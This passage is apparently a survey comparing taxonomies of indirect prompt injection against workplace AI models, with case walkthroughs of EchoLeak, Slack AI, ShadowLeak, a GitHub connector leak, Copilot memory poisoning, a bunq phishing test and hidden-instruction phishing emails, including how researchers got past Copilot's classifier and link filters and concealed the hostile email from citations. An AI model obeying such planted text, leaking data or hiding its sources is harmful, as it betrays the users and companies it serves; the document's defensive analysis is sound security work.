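| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

One of the five-stage cases is Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024. It spread between email assistants by getting each one to copy the hostile text into its outgoing mail. In another five-stage case, from August 2025, a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to open a video call on the victim's phone.

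According to this table, 22 cases reached at least four stages. The figure is at least 21 in the paper's abstract and at least 15 in its introduction, so it is worth checking the list of cases before quoting a number.

### Where the malware analogy is weak

The total of 22 cases that reach four stages depends on what counts as a stage. In five of them, the fourth stage is retrieval-dependent persistence, which means that the hostile text stayed in a mailbox, document or chat channel until the assistant retrieved it. Nearly any injection by email would meet that definition. If this kind of persistence didn't count as a stage, the total would be 17.

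CVE-2025-32711, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the five. Brodt and colleagues also list privilege escalation as a stage of this attack, but the step they describe is Copilot automatically mixing retrieved content into its context, which is not jailbreaking as they define it. Under a stricter reading, the attack had only two stages, entry and theft. Microsoft still scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, so the number of stages is a poor guide to severity.

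Privilege escalation is the loosest part of the analogy. Brodt and colleagues concede that an LLM has no user accounts or administrator access to take over, so they redefine privilege as how readily the model uses abilities it already has. They also note that initial access may be enough if the attacker wants something the model would ordinarily do. This is common in workplaces. Priya's assistant sends mail as part of its job, so an attacker who wants a message sent may have no safety training to overcome.

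Other stages are optional too. Attackers can skip reconnaissance if they already know the product, and they can do without command and control. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip or merge stages, or carry out several at once, and that the chain is "not a rigid taxonomy". This weakens one argument for using a kill chain, which is that breaking any link stops the attack. For example, blocking command and control does not stop an attacker who uses an email to steal a file in one step.

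The most malware-like behaviour is also rare among the 36 cases. None went beyond five stages, and only two achieved command and control through prompts alone. In some others, the attacker used the LLM to run code and then installed ordinary malware, so the LLM provided only the initial access.

The share of cases with four or more stages rose from 7 of 12 in 2024 to 15 of 21 in the last period, but this is at most weak evidence of a trend because these are prominent cases, not a sample of all attacks. Researchers may have stopped publishing simple demonstrations once it was well known that they worked. Products also gained memory and more tools over those years, which gave attackers more stages to reach.

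The malware analogy fits persistence and spread best. A text that copies itself from one mailbox to the next behaves like a worm, and a company that treats it as a single bad answer will clean up only one mailbox. The chain of stages is a useful checklist of what might happen after the text gets in, even if few attacks follow it in order.

### Sorting by damage and by how attackers produce the text

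Security teams traditionally divide damage into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) applies this division to attacks on real products, and Rehberger found most of these attacks himself. The paper describes eight scenarios under confidentiality, five under integrity and three under availability. Of the 36 cases in the kill chain, 12 are also his, so the kill chain's trend partly reflects what one researcher chose to investigate.

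His account of how vendors responded is more revealing than his classification. Vendors often had concrete fixes for leaks, such as refusing to load images from unknown sites or asking the user before sending an email. For loss of integrity, he reports that they had all settled on a notice that AI makes mistakes. If Priya's assistant gives her a false delivery date, she can't tell from such a notice which date to distrust.

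The confidentiality, integrity and availability headings overlap. Rehberger lists invisible characters under integrity but also describes an attack that used them to leak email, which is a breach of confidentiality. ChatGPT's memory appears under both confidentiality and availability, because an instruction planted there can leak later conversations or make the assistant refuse to answer. If a company assigned one team to each heading, two teams might investigate the same memory feature.

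Wang and colleagues classify attacks by the method used to generate the text. Of the 37 papers they cover, 23 use heuristic methods, which rely on human design or simple rules, and 14 use optimisation, in which a program searches for text that works. The method gives some idea of what an attacker needs. Six of the 14 optimisation papers use gradients, which can be calculated only with access to the model's internal parameters. Outsiders can't get that access for a closed commercial model. The other eight need only the model's responses or similar feedback.

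The sorting isn't entirely consistent. One of the heuristic categories, structural encoding, describes what the text looks like, and either a person or a program could produce such text. Wang and colleagues also record several properties alongside the main axis, including the attacker's goal. By their count, 30 of the papers attack integrity and only four attack confidentiality, whereas half of Rehberger's scenarios are leaks and Brodt and colleagues find that data theft is the most common outcome. Labelling explains part of this gap, because Wang and colleagues usually count the hijacking of an agent as a loss of integrity, and a hijacked agent can go on to leak data. But academic researchers may also have paid less attention to theft than the people testing real products have.

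### Which question each axis answers

| Scheme | Axis | What a reviewer can find out | What the axis leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIAtlas | Construction | Which kinds of wording a model or filter has to resist | The source of the text, the attacker's goal and what the assistant can reach |
| Promptware kill chain | Stage | Where a company could interrupt an attack after the text gets in | Why the wording worked, and how serious the result was |
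| Rehberger | Damage | What the company could lose | Which weakness let the attack succeed |
| Wang and colleagues | Generation of the text | What skill, access and computing an attacker needs | What happens after the model complies |

If a filter vendor quotes a high detection rate, a reviewer at Priya's company could use PIAtlas to ask which of the six classes the test attacks belonged to, because Damianakis and Psounis found that common agent benchmarks test only two to four of them. The answer won't show whether the filter scans tickets as well as mail, which is a question about how attacks are delivered. Delivery was a major factor in many of the 13 public incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined.

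The kill chain is more useful for reviewing the assistant's memory and its mail connector. Suppose a hostile ticket leads the assistant to save a note, and the note later causes it to send a customer the wrong price. The label "Social Engineering" points to a better filter, and "persistence" points to requiring approval for new notes. Either measure might have stopped the attack, so both labels are worth recording.

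None of the four main axes covers the task Priya had given the assistant, although the same sentence in a ticket can be an attack during one task and a legitimate instruction during another.

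## Classifying an attack together with the user's task and the system

In November 2026, Chang and colleagues, a team from Microsoft, the University of New South Wales and ETH Zurich, published a taxonomy that classifies the injected instruction together with the task the user authorised and the relevant facts about the system, such as which sources it trusts, which tools it has and what it stores in memory. They treat the system as a black box, using only facts that someone could observe from outside or find in its documentation.

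Most other schemes, including Damianakis and Psounis's, focus on the attacker's text. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) divides an injection into seven components, including the carrier, the payload and the return channel through which the attacker gets a result. Two of the seven describe the environment, but none describes the user's task.

### One sentence, three tasks

Suppose the contract with Northgate contains a sentence asking the reader to send the signed delivery schedule to an address printed below it. If Priya asks for a summary, the assistant shouldn't send anything, but if she asks it to carry out the delivery steps, it should send the schedule, as in Chang and colleagues' example of the completed report. If she asks for a German translation, it should translate the sentence without obeying it or leaving it out.

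If an attacker had added the sentence, sending the schedule during the summary would be a successful injection, but sending it during the delivery steps would look exactly like doing what Priya asked.

A filter that deletes anything resembling an instruction would work for the summary but would spoil the other two tasks. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*. In one kind of test, the model lists the universities in a document that contains an inserted question about where Stanford is. A model that obeys the inserted text answers the question, one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it does neither.

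Hermon and colleagues tested 48 configurations of models and defences, and none did well at both resisting the inserted text and preserving it. The most secure configurations resisted it 99.3% of the time but preserved it only 71% to 74% of the time. The model that preserved it most often (96.5% of the time) resisted it only 47.8% of the time. They conclude that no single setting is right everywhere, because applications differ in how much harm a hijacked answer or a missing sentence does.

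*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an indirect injection as occurring when an agent follows an instruction from a source that the system hasn't authenticated and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. If a user asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website, the recipe's oven temperature is a legitimate instruction under this definition. An email that gets a summarising assistant to send out customer data is an attack. Applying the definition requires knowing which text caused the action, who wrote that text and what the user wanted. The paper calls the functions that would supply this information "oracles" and acknowledges that real systems can only approximate them.

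Their definition works poorly for attacks that stay inside the task. In one of their examples, a recipe page tells the assistant which payment card to use for the ingredients. They call this a violation, but paying serves the task, and their definition of indirect injection requires an action that doesn't. Their general formula for a secure action also seems to allow the payment. Chang and colleagues handle such cases better because they record how an attack relates to the task but don't use that relation to decide whether it is an attack.

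### The two tests for a dimension

Chang and colleagues call their axes dimensions. A dimension has to pass two tests:

1. **Distinctness.** It captures a difference that no other dimension can fully express. Two dimensions may still be related.
2. **Effect on defences.** Moving an attack from one category to the other changes whether an existing defence can stop it, what the defence must observe, where it must intervene, or which assumptions and losses of fidelity it depends on.

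They illustrate the second test with an assistant that reads untrusted documents and has a long-term memory. An information-flow defence, such as the one by Costa and colleagues, limits what untrusted text can cause, so it can stop a hostile document from triggering a payment. But if the document gets the assistant to save a rule that memory later presents as trusted, the defence would not restrict it. This can happen even when the defence works as designed, so the company also needs controls on what enters memory and how the assistant reuses it. The classification therefore includes a dimension for whether an attack changes memory.

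### The nine dimensions

Each dimension has two categories. Chang and colleagues don't rank the categories by difficulty, because difficulty depends on the application. For example, an instruction in an HTML comment is hidden from a person looking at the web page but visible to a detector that reads the page's code.

The **source label** is the status, trusted or untrusted, that the system's policy gives to a source. If a company trusts internal mail, a sentence is trusted in a colleague's email but untrusted in a stranger's. A defence must have access to the label of each passage. Even then, restrictions on untrusted text do not cover attacks by a hostile employee, or by an outsider who has got text into a trusted store. For those attacks, a person or a classifier has to judge the content itself.

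**2. Fragmentation.** In a single-payload attack, one text contains all the attacker's instructions, even if the assistant takes many steps to carry them out. In a multi-payload attack, the attacker spreads the instructions over several inputs. One web page might contain a fairly ordinary request and direct the assistant to a second page, which contains the harmful part. A filter that checks each page separately may pass both, so the defence needs to connect material from different sources and sometimes from different turns of the conversation.

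**3. Presentation visibility.** An injected instruction is classified as visible or hidden relative to a stated view, such as the page as a browser displays it or as a screen reader presents it. Visibility matters most when the defence is a person who checks the source before approving an action, because that person must be able to see everything the model received.

**4. Instruction interpretability.** An instruction is directly interpretable if a reviewer who can see it would understand it without translating, decoding or reassembling it. Otherwise, it requires transformation. An encoded string on the screen is visible but still requires transformation. The classification also depends on the reviewer, since a sentence in Polish is directly interpretable only to someone who reads Polish. A detector should be able to read whatever the assistant's model can read, but a small detector often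 can't. Encoding doesn't guarantee that an attack gets through, because a strange string may itself arouse suspicion.

**5. Unconditional or conditional.** A conditional instruction takes effect only if a condition is met, for example if the user asks to pay an invoice. Some defences run the agent on a substitute task, or on one with a known answer, and watch for odd behaviour. Such a trial may miss a conditional instruction, because it has to meet the condition to trigger the instruction, and the defender may not know the condition.

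**6. Agent state modification: non-agent-modifying or agent-modifying.** An agent-modifying attack aims to change something the agent keeps for later, such as a memory, a preference, a skill or a configuration setting. Changing an outside record, such as a customer's address, doesn't count. The defence must track what the agent writes to its stored state, where that material came from, and when the agent uses it again.

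**7. Topic relation (off-topic or on-topic).** If a user asks for a summary of an invoice, an injected instruction to advertise an unrelated product is off-topic, while one to report a lower total is on-topic. A defence that fixes the permitted actions in advance can block some off-topic instructions. To block on-topic ones, it has to distinguish the attacker's instruction from the content the user asked about, which is harder because both concern the same invoice.

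**8. Intended effect.** Tool-selection manipulation adds, removes, replaces or reorders the assistant's actions. Content-only manipulation keeps the actions but changes their details, such as the recipient of a payment, or changes the wording of the answer. An attack that does both gets the tool-selection label. A defence that checks only the names and order of the tools will miss a payment the user expected that goes to the wrong account.

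Costa and colleagues' system can check each detail separately. It can require that the recipient of a message was chosen in a trusted context while letting the body draw on an untrusted web page. This would stop an attacker from changing the recipient, but not from putting a false date in the body.

**9. Original-task completion (task disrupting or task preserving).** If a user asks the assistant to send a report to a supervisor, an injection that diverts the report to the attacker is task disrupting, while one that sends it to both is task preserving. An incorrect result also counts as disruption. A defence has to check whether the assistant did anything else, not only whether the supervisor received the report.

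The nine labels require different evidence. Fragmentation, interpretability and conditionality depend mainly on the injected text. Topic relation, intended effect and task completion also require the user's request, and intended effect requires a list of the tools. The other three depend on the system's trust policy, display and memory. If Priya's security team finds a hostile ticket but has no record of what she asked, it can't assign the three labels that require her request.

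### 512 combinations and three dependencies

Nine dimensions with two categories each give 2⁹ = 512 nominal combinations. Chang and colleagues wrote an example of each for a fictional email assistant. The examples describe what each attack is meant to do, so they show that every combination can be expressed, but not that every attack works.

Many systems face fewer combinations. For a tool that summarises one untrusted document, keeps no memory and has no place where text could be hidden from the user, three dimensions have only one possible category, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Priya's assistant has trusted sources, a memory and many places to hide text, so none of these reductions applies.

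Some dimensions affect others, and Chang and colleagues describe three such dependencies:

- **Condition and topic.** An attacker can make an instruction active only when the user's question matches a chosen subject, so that it is always on-topic when it takes effect.
- **Source label and stored state.** An attacker can get text into a trusted source, or have the agent save a rule that it later treats as trusted. Either way, the attack avoids the restrictions on untrusted text.
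- **Intended effect and task completion.** A content-only, task-preserving attack leaves both the sequence of actions and the requested result intact. For example, the assistant might answer Priya correctly and then add a recommendation for the attacker's company. Checks on its actions and on task completion would both pass.

The total of 512 comes from treating the nine dimensions as independent, with two possible values each, so it better describes the size of the labelling scheme than the number of separate threats.

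### Intended and observed behaviour

Three labels (state modification, intended effect and task completion) describe what the attacker's text is designed to cause. Chang and colleagues record the actual results separately, because an agent may behave differently each time it runs and labels based on results would change too. For example, an attack designed to let the user's task finish keeps the task-preserving label even when a weak agent fails to finish the task.

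This works well for a collection of test attacks, where the text is available, but it is less convenient for investigating an incident. Someone who knows only the outcome of OpenAI's browser demonstration can't tell whether the planted email told the agent to drop the out-of-office reply or the agent lost track of it.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures observed agent behavior in attacks on memory. It separately assesses whether the source had the authority to set a rule, whether the agent retained the rule, and whether it adopted the rule in a later decision. In one example, an imported note tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. Someone removes the note, and the user asks for a routine summary in a new session. The agent produces a complete summary with the wrong recipient.

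Their benchmark has 288 such cases. When the agent had retained an indirect injection, it adopted the attacker's choice in 59% to 76% of later sessions across four combinations of agent and model. In an average of 56% of eligible sessions, it adopted the attacker's choice while formally completing the task and showing no anomaly in how it worked.

*MemHarmBench* and Chang and colleagues define "completed" differently. *MemHarmBench* ignores the attacked value when it checks completion, so the expense summary counts as complete. By Chang and colleagues' definition, an attack designed to produce that summary is task disrupting, because the result is incorrect. Comparisons between the two need to account for this difference, particularly since "disrupting" suggests a visible failure and the user might see nothing wrong.

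The task in the first session also made the rules in that benchmark more likely to be retained, because it explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with four models, and found that outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its own memory files. Text that the researchers had already planted in those files did influence the agents, and it could persist across sessions. The findings from the two studies are compatible, since the systems differed and a request to adopt a convention invites the agent to save something. They also support including the user's task in the classification, because the same hostile note is probably more dangerous when the user has just asked the assistant to learn from the document.

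An injection that the model obeys may still reveal nothing new to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but never obeys untrusted text. It counts as a leak only what the attacker can learn from the first agent but not from the reference agent.

If a user has authorised an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injected instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that an ordinary meeting request wouldn't. If the injected text also gets the assistant to include a password reset code, that is a leak, because the reference agent would never send one. By this standard, an injection that made the assistant tell Northgate's buyer the new delivery date would be harmless if Priya's authorised plan already included doing so.

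Dongol's comparison needs a plan fixed before the agent reads any untrusted text, so it doesn't cover an assistant that decides what to search for next after reading an email. It also covers only leaks, so it would miss an injection that made the assistant give Priya a false date.

### One case under two trust policies

The shared drive at Priya's company contains a PDF of a supplier's delivery schedule. To conceal a delay, someone at the supplier has added a plain, visible sentence to the PDF telling AI assistants to report that the part will arrive on time. Priya asks her assistant whether the delivery date she gave Northgate still holds, and the assistant retrieves the PDF.

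The company's inventory labels everything on the drive as trusted. The table shows the labels under that policy, then under one that treats files written by outsiders as untrusted. In the last column, the original policy applies, but Priya instead asks which days the supplier is closed.

| Dimension | Drive trusted | Outsiders' files untrusted | Drive trusted, different question |
|---|---|---|---|
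| Source label | Trusted | **Untrusted** | Trusted |
| Fragmentation | Single-payload | Single-payload | Single-payload |
| Visibility | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Interpretability | Directly interpretable | Directly interpretable | Directly interpretable |
| Conditionality | Unconditional | Unconditional | Unconditional |
| State modification | Non agent modifying | Non agent modifying | Non agent modifying |
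| Topic relation | On-topic | On-topic | **Off-topic** |
| Intended effect | Content-only | Content-only | Content-only |
| Task completion | Task disrupting | Task disrupting | **Task preserving** |

Changing the trust policy changes only the source label. The sentence, its author and the danger to Priya stay the same, but the new label gives a defence based on labels a basis for restricting what the PDF can cause the assistant to do.

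How much this helps depends on what Priya does next. Costa and colleagues check actions but not replies to the user, so she could still see the false answer under either policy. But if she asks the assistant to email the date to Northgate, and everything else in its context is trusted, their check on consequential actions would block the email under the new policy and allow it under the old one.

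*Trident*'s policy labels every source untrusted and lets nothing change that label while the agent is running, so only the middle column of labels could apply.

Changing Priya's question affects two labels. The sentence about the part no longer concerns what she asked, and she can still get a correct list of closing days with a false statement added. A reviewer could argue that both questions are about the supplier's schedule and keep the on-topic label. Similar disagreements came up when Chang and colleagues tested whether language models could do the labelling.

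### How well models reproduced the human labels

The labelling study covered 1,049 attack instances that people had already labelled. Of these, 949 came from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and team chat. Another 95 came from IPIArena, which is based on a public attack competition, and five came from Trojan Hippo, which covers delayed attacks on memory. Four OpenAI models received the same instructions and definitions.

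The models labelled only six of the dimensions. Chang and colleagues left out the source label because they didn't assess which sources each system trusts. Ordinary code assigned fragmentation and interpretability, so the full agreement on those two isn't evidence about the models' judgement. The code checks only for certain encodings, but the definition of interpretability is broader, so the code would presumably label a Polish sentence as directly interpretable even for a reviewer who reads only English.

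The three newer models generally matched the human labels more often than GPT-5.4-mini did on topic relation and task completion, especially for the banking tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna did about as well as the more expensive GPT-5.6-Terra. It labelled the whole set for about $0.91, so cost is unlikely to stop anyone from using the taxonomy.

Chang and colleagues publish four examples of disagreement:

| User's task | What the attack asks for | Human label | Model's label |
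|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a bill | A different transfer, which reveals the user's music subscription | Off-topic | On-topic |
| Pay a bill | A transfer of as much money as possible to another account | Tool-selection | Content-only |
| List the people invited to an event | Forwarding a private email | Task preserving | Task disrupting |
| Find another medical appointment | Cancelling an appointment if a sum has a certain result, with the sum supplied | Unconditional | Conditional |

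In the third example, the model seems to have mistakenly treated forwarding the email as a replacement for the answer, although the attack included no such instruction. The other three examples depend on conventions. The model labelled the music subscription attack on-topic because both tasks involve a transfer, but the written rules require a shared objective. For the large transfer, Chang and colleagues suggest that finding the maximum amount might need an extra balance check, which would change the sequence of actions. However, no reason was recorded for the human label, and the model's explanation that only the recipient and amount changed is reasonable.

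The human label for the medical appointment follows a rule that a condition doesn't count if the attack text already makes it true. This rule is somewhat inconsistent with the general definition, which allows a condition to be met immediately. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a different convention would lead to the model's answer.

They suggest that each operator define more precisely what counts as on-topic in its application. Their study treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but a travel company might prefer to treat them as one. Local definitions would make labels more consistent within a company but harder to compare between companies, and comparison is one of the main reasons to have a shared vocabulary.

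The total of 1,049 also overstates the variety of the test. The 560 instances from AgentDojo's office suite combine 40 user tasks with a set of attack goals, which implies 14 goals. The model is told to judge conditionality from the attack text alone, so on that dimension the 560 instances contain roughly 14 different problems. Chang and colleagues don't report how often two people would assign the same label. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether a model that disagrees with the reference label is wrong or whether people would disagree on the case too.

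### What the nine labels leave out

The two-way categories are easy to apply but lose detail, most obviously in the source label, where a buyer who has dealt with Priya for years gets the same label as an anonymous web page. Wang and colleagues' survey of attack papers uses a third level, "partially trusted", for retrieved collections and training data. Costa and colleagues' method can record the set of people who might have written each passage.

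The taxonomy covers only indirect injection. Chang and colleagues treat the user's instructions as the task and judge everything else against it, so the taxonomy excludes attacks in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. It is also unclear where the taxonomy would place a suspicious email that Priya pastes into the chat window.

Chang and colleagues don't claim that their nine dimensions are complete, and they mention modality (whether the instruction arrives as text, image or audio) and spread between agents as possible additions for systems where these matter. Modality seems to pass both of their tests for Priya's assistant. An instruction in a photograph attached to a ticket can be visible and directly interpretable, so no existing dimension distinguishes it from the same words typed into the ticket. Modality also changes what a defence must observe, because the filter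 has to read images too. The case for spread is similar, since the Morris II worm copied itself into outgoing mail and none of the nine dimensions would distinguish it from an injection that sends one unwanted message.

The labels also give little information about harm. An injection that emails the internal chat to a competitor and one that emails a joke to a colleague could get the same nine labels, so Priya's company would have to record separately what was sent and who received it.

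## Public incidents in workplace assistants and how each scheme classifies them

Security researchers have used prompt injection to attack several real assistants that resemble Priya's. The best documented attack is EchoLeak, which targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). Its discoverers published a full account, so it is a good test of the classifications.

### EchoLeak

Copilot answers an employee's questions using their mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email them. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports that Aim Labs, a security research team, used one such email to get Copilot to send private data to an outside server. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email; they didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

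The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the conversation so far, any mail or files Copilot had fetched, and details the application loads in advance, such as the user's name.

Microsoft already had a classifier to catch injections, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a restriction on where the chat page could load images from. The researchers got past all three. They also got Copilot to leave the hostile email out of the sources it cited, so an employee who checked the sources would have found nothing odd.

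Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Public disclosure followed on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* adds that customers didn't need to do anything, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its side. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before the fix.

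It wasn't the first flaw of this kind in Copilot. Rehberger describes one from February 2024, in which a phishing email got Copilot to search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, which sent the data out if the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Labs reported an attack that needed no click. In both cases the hostile text came by email and the private data came from the user's own sources. The attacks differed mainly in how the data got out, which suggests that blocking one route left the underlying weakness in place. Gavish (2026) makes a similar point about Google's own multi-source assistant in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

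### Five other cases

**Slack AI.** In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor disclosed an attack on Slack's assistant, which answers questions from a company's chat messages. As Damianakis and Psounis describe it, the hostile text was in a public channel, which any ordinary member of the workspace can join. The assistant retrieved the text and showed the user a link that looked like part of an error message, and data leaked through that link.

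Priya's company labels its internal chat as trusted, so the six pairs of untrusted and confidential sources in its inventory wouldn't cover this attack. The attacker would need a workspace account, but an unhappy employee would already have one.

In the **GitHub connector** incident, an attacker put hostile text in an issue (a public report of a bug or request) in a public code repository. When a user asked an agent to deal with the issue, the agent took information from the user's private repositories and published it in a proposed code change that anyone could read. The agent used a single connector to read the hostile text, access the private data and publish it. At Priya's company, the nearest equivalent is a customer's ticket that she asks the assistant to resolve.

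Chang and colleagues classify this attack as on-topic and task-preserving, because the theft happened alongside the work the user requested. A check of whether the assistant had dealt with the issue would therefore have passed.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. Hidden text in an email led the agent to search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to an outside site. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

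The request that carried the data came from the service's own servers, so it might have left no trace in the user's browser or in their company's computer-monitoring software.

**Memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot.** A user asked Copilot to summarise an ordinary-looking document, and it did. Depending on what the user did next, an instruction from the document could then enter Copilot's saved memory and affect later conversations, including answers that contained the user's secrets. Chang and colleagues label this attack conditional and agent-modifying.

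They also label it content-only, which is debatable. If Copilot saves a memory by calling a tool, the attack adds an action the user didn't request, so by their own rule it should count as tool-selection manipulation.

**The bunq assistant.** This assistant serves a bank's customers, but its weakness closely matches one in Priya's inventory. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) reports a controlled test on bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent a customer €0.02 with hostile text in the payment description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to confirm their identity.

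The finance database at Priya's company has the same kind of field, a reference line that customers fill in when they pay. The attacker in the bunq test aimed to trick the customer into revealing information, so the assistant didn't need to send anything out. NIST's taxonomy classifies this as a privacy attack that obtains information from the user. Willison's trifecta fits it less well because it focuses on what the agent can send out.

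bunq had guardrails, but the payment description didn't look hostile when read by itself. Vissers and Van hamme say that they and the bank confirmed that its changes fixed the problem. They list several possible remedies, including withholding unneeded transaction fields from the model and limiting outbound links, without saying which ones bunq adopted.

### EchoLeak under six schemes

Some of EchoLeak's labels come from published work. The rest are readings, which apply a scheme's definitions to Ravia's account of the attack.

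| Scheme | Labels for EchoLeak | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP 2026 | Prompt Injection (LLM01), Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02), Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) | Published by Ravia, converted here to the 2026 numbers |
| OWASP 2026, further entries | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09), Improper Output Handling (LLM10) | Reading |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015), with resource control and a privacy objective | Reading |
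| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051), Data from AI Services (AML.T0085), LLM Response Rendering | Reading |
| Promptware kill chain | Initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, actions on objective | Published by Brodt and colleagues |
| PIAtlas | Instruction Manipulation, Social Engineering | Published by Damianakis and Psounis |
| Nine dimensions that don't depend on the user's task | Untrusted source, single-payload, visible, directly interpretable, unconditional, non agent modifying | Reading |
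| Nine dimensions that do | Off-topic, content-only, task preserving | Reading; the first and last are uncertain |

Ravia gives the OWASP labels as LLM01, LLM02 and LLM04 without naming the edition, so they needed converting. The 2025 list was current at the time, and its fourth entry was Data and Model Poisoning. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order, in which supply chain risks are fourth and poisoning is fifth. Someone who copied Ravia's LLM04 into a 2026 incident log would therefore record poisoning as a supply chain attack.

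Ravia considers LLM01 the best single fit. LLM10 also seems to apply, because the data left when the chat page loaded an image. The case for LLM09 is weaker and rests on the researchers' efforts to make Copilot retrieve the email for a wide range of questions.

How the data left also determines the ATLAS label. Copilot didn't send the data through a tool call, so the label is LLM Response Rendering, which covers leaks that happen when a program displays the model's answer. A security team that monitored only tool calls would have seen nothing unusual.

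The content-only label follows from the same fact. Chang and colleagues give that label to a similar attack, in which text in a model's answer made a Mac's terminal program leak data from a spreadsheet. The other two labels in the last row of the table are harder to assign because they depend on what the user asked, and EchoLeak's researchers designed it to work with many different questions. Collecting secrets would be off-topic for most of those questions. Ravia doesn't say whether Copilot still answered the question properly, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed would presumably want it to.

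The email's text was visible to anyone who opened it, but the attack didn't require anyone to open it. The text got past the classifier because it looked like instructions for the recipient and never mentioned AI. Damianakis and Psounis classify this as Instruction Manipulation, and also as Social Engineering because the text gave a false reason for not citing the email.

Ravia argues that all these labels are too broad and proposes a new one, "LLM scope violation". It covers attacks in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. Ravia compares it to "stack overflow", the name for one type of buffer overflow, a memory error. Having a name for that type helped engineers develop a specific protection against it.

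EchoLeak was dangerous because it combined an outsider's email with a company's internal data, and the proposed label, scope violation, captures this. Costa and colleagues' labels do too, without a new term, since the mixture would be labeled untrusted and secret. Scope violations are hard to detect because legitimate requests can involve the same combination. Priya's question about Northgate also requires the assistant to relate an outsider's email to internal messages, and the only difference is that she asked for it. A detector would have to know what she had consented to. Aim Labs developed a product to detect scope violations, so it also had a commercial reason to promote the term.

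### Thirteen incidents by construction

Damianakis and Psounis labelled thirteen incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026, including EchoLeak and Slack AI. The second column of the table counts the main version of each attack, and the third adds published variants.

| PIAtlas class | Incidents | Including variants |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Manipulation | 13 | 13 |
| Structural Spoofing | 5 | 6 |
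| Obfuscation | 1 | 2 |
| Social Engineering | 2 | 2 |
| Scenario Framing | 2 | 2 |
| Output Coercion | 2 | 2 |

No incident fell under more than three classes. Excluding the variants, four incidents fell under Instruction Manipulation alone, six under two classes and three under three. The four single-class attacks used no disguise or persuasion that the taxonomy recognises. One was a plain, fully visible sentence on a web page, addressed to OpenAI's Atlas browser.

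Delivery often mattered most. In seven of the thirteen cases, at least one version hid the text from people, for example in a comment that a web page doesn't display. In others, the important step was getting data out through an address that the product already allowed. Damianakis and Psounis concede that PIAtlas therefore doesn't show where most of an attacker's effort goes.

The low number of classes is weak evidence of what attackers can do. A researcher who gets a plain instruction to work has no reason to add to it, so simple attacks may only reflect weak defences. Damianakis and Psounis also warn that their sample is small and leans towards systems with tools. Many of the incidents involve coding agents or browsers, and only EchoLeak and Slack AI involve an assistant that searches a company's own messages. The discoverer of one incident withheld the attack text, so the incident's label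 depends on his description.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers carried out all six attacks described individually above, and none of the accounts reports a victim. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also reports no use of the attack in the wild, but it relies on Aim Labs for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

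Microsoft's assurance deserves some weight because the company runs the servers and has the logs. But outsiders can't check it, and victims might never notice such attacks. EchoLeak could keep the hostile email out of Copilot's cited sources, and ShadowLeak could leave nothing for the user's company to find. "No known exploitation" is therefore weaker evidence here than for an attack that leaves traces on the victim's computer.

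The evidence of hostile use is firmer for simpler aims. Microsoft's February 2026 report describes companies that plant advertising in assistants' memories, although these companies are marketers rather than thieves. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each email combined an ordinary lure for the recipient, such as a password-protected attachment, with hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might still present it as legitimate or urgent in an inbox summary.

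Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority item about changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary might then send money to the attacker.

These emails show that criminals have started writing for assistants as well as people. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Mascellino reports what the hidden text could make an assistant do, but not how often assistants followed it.

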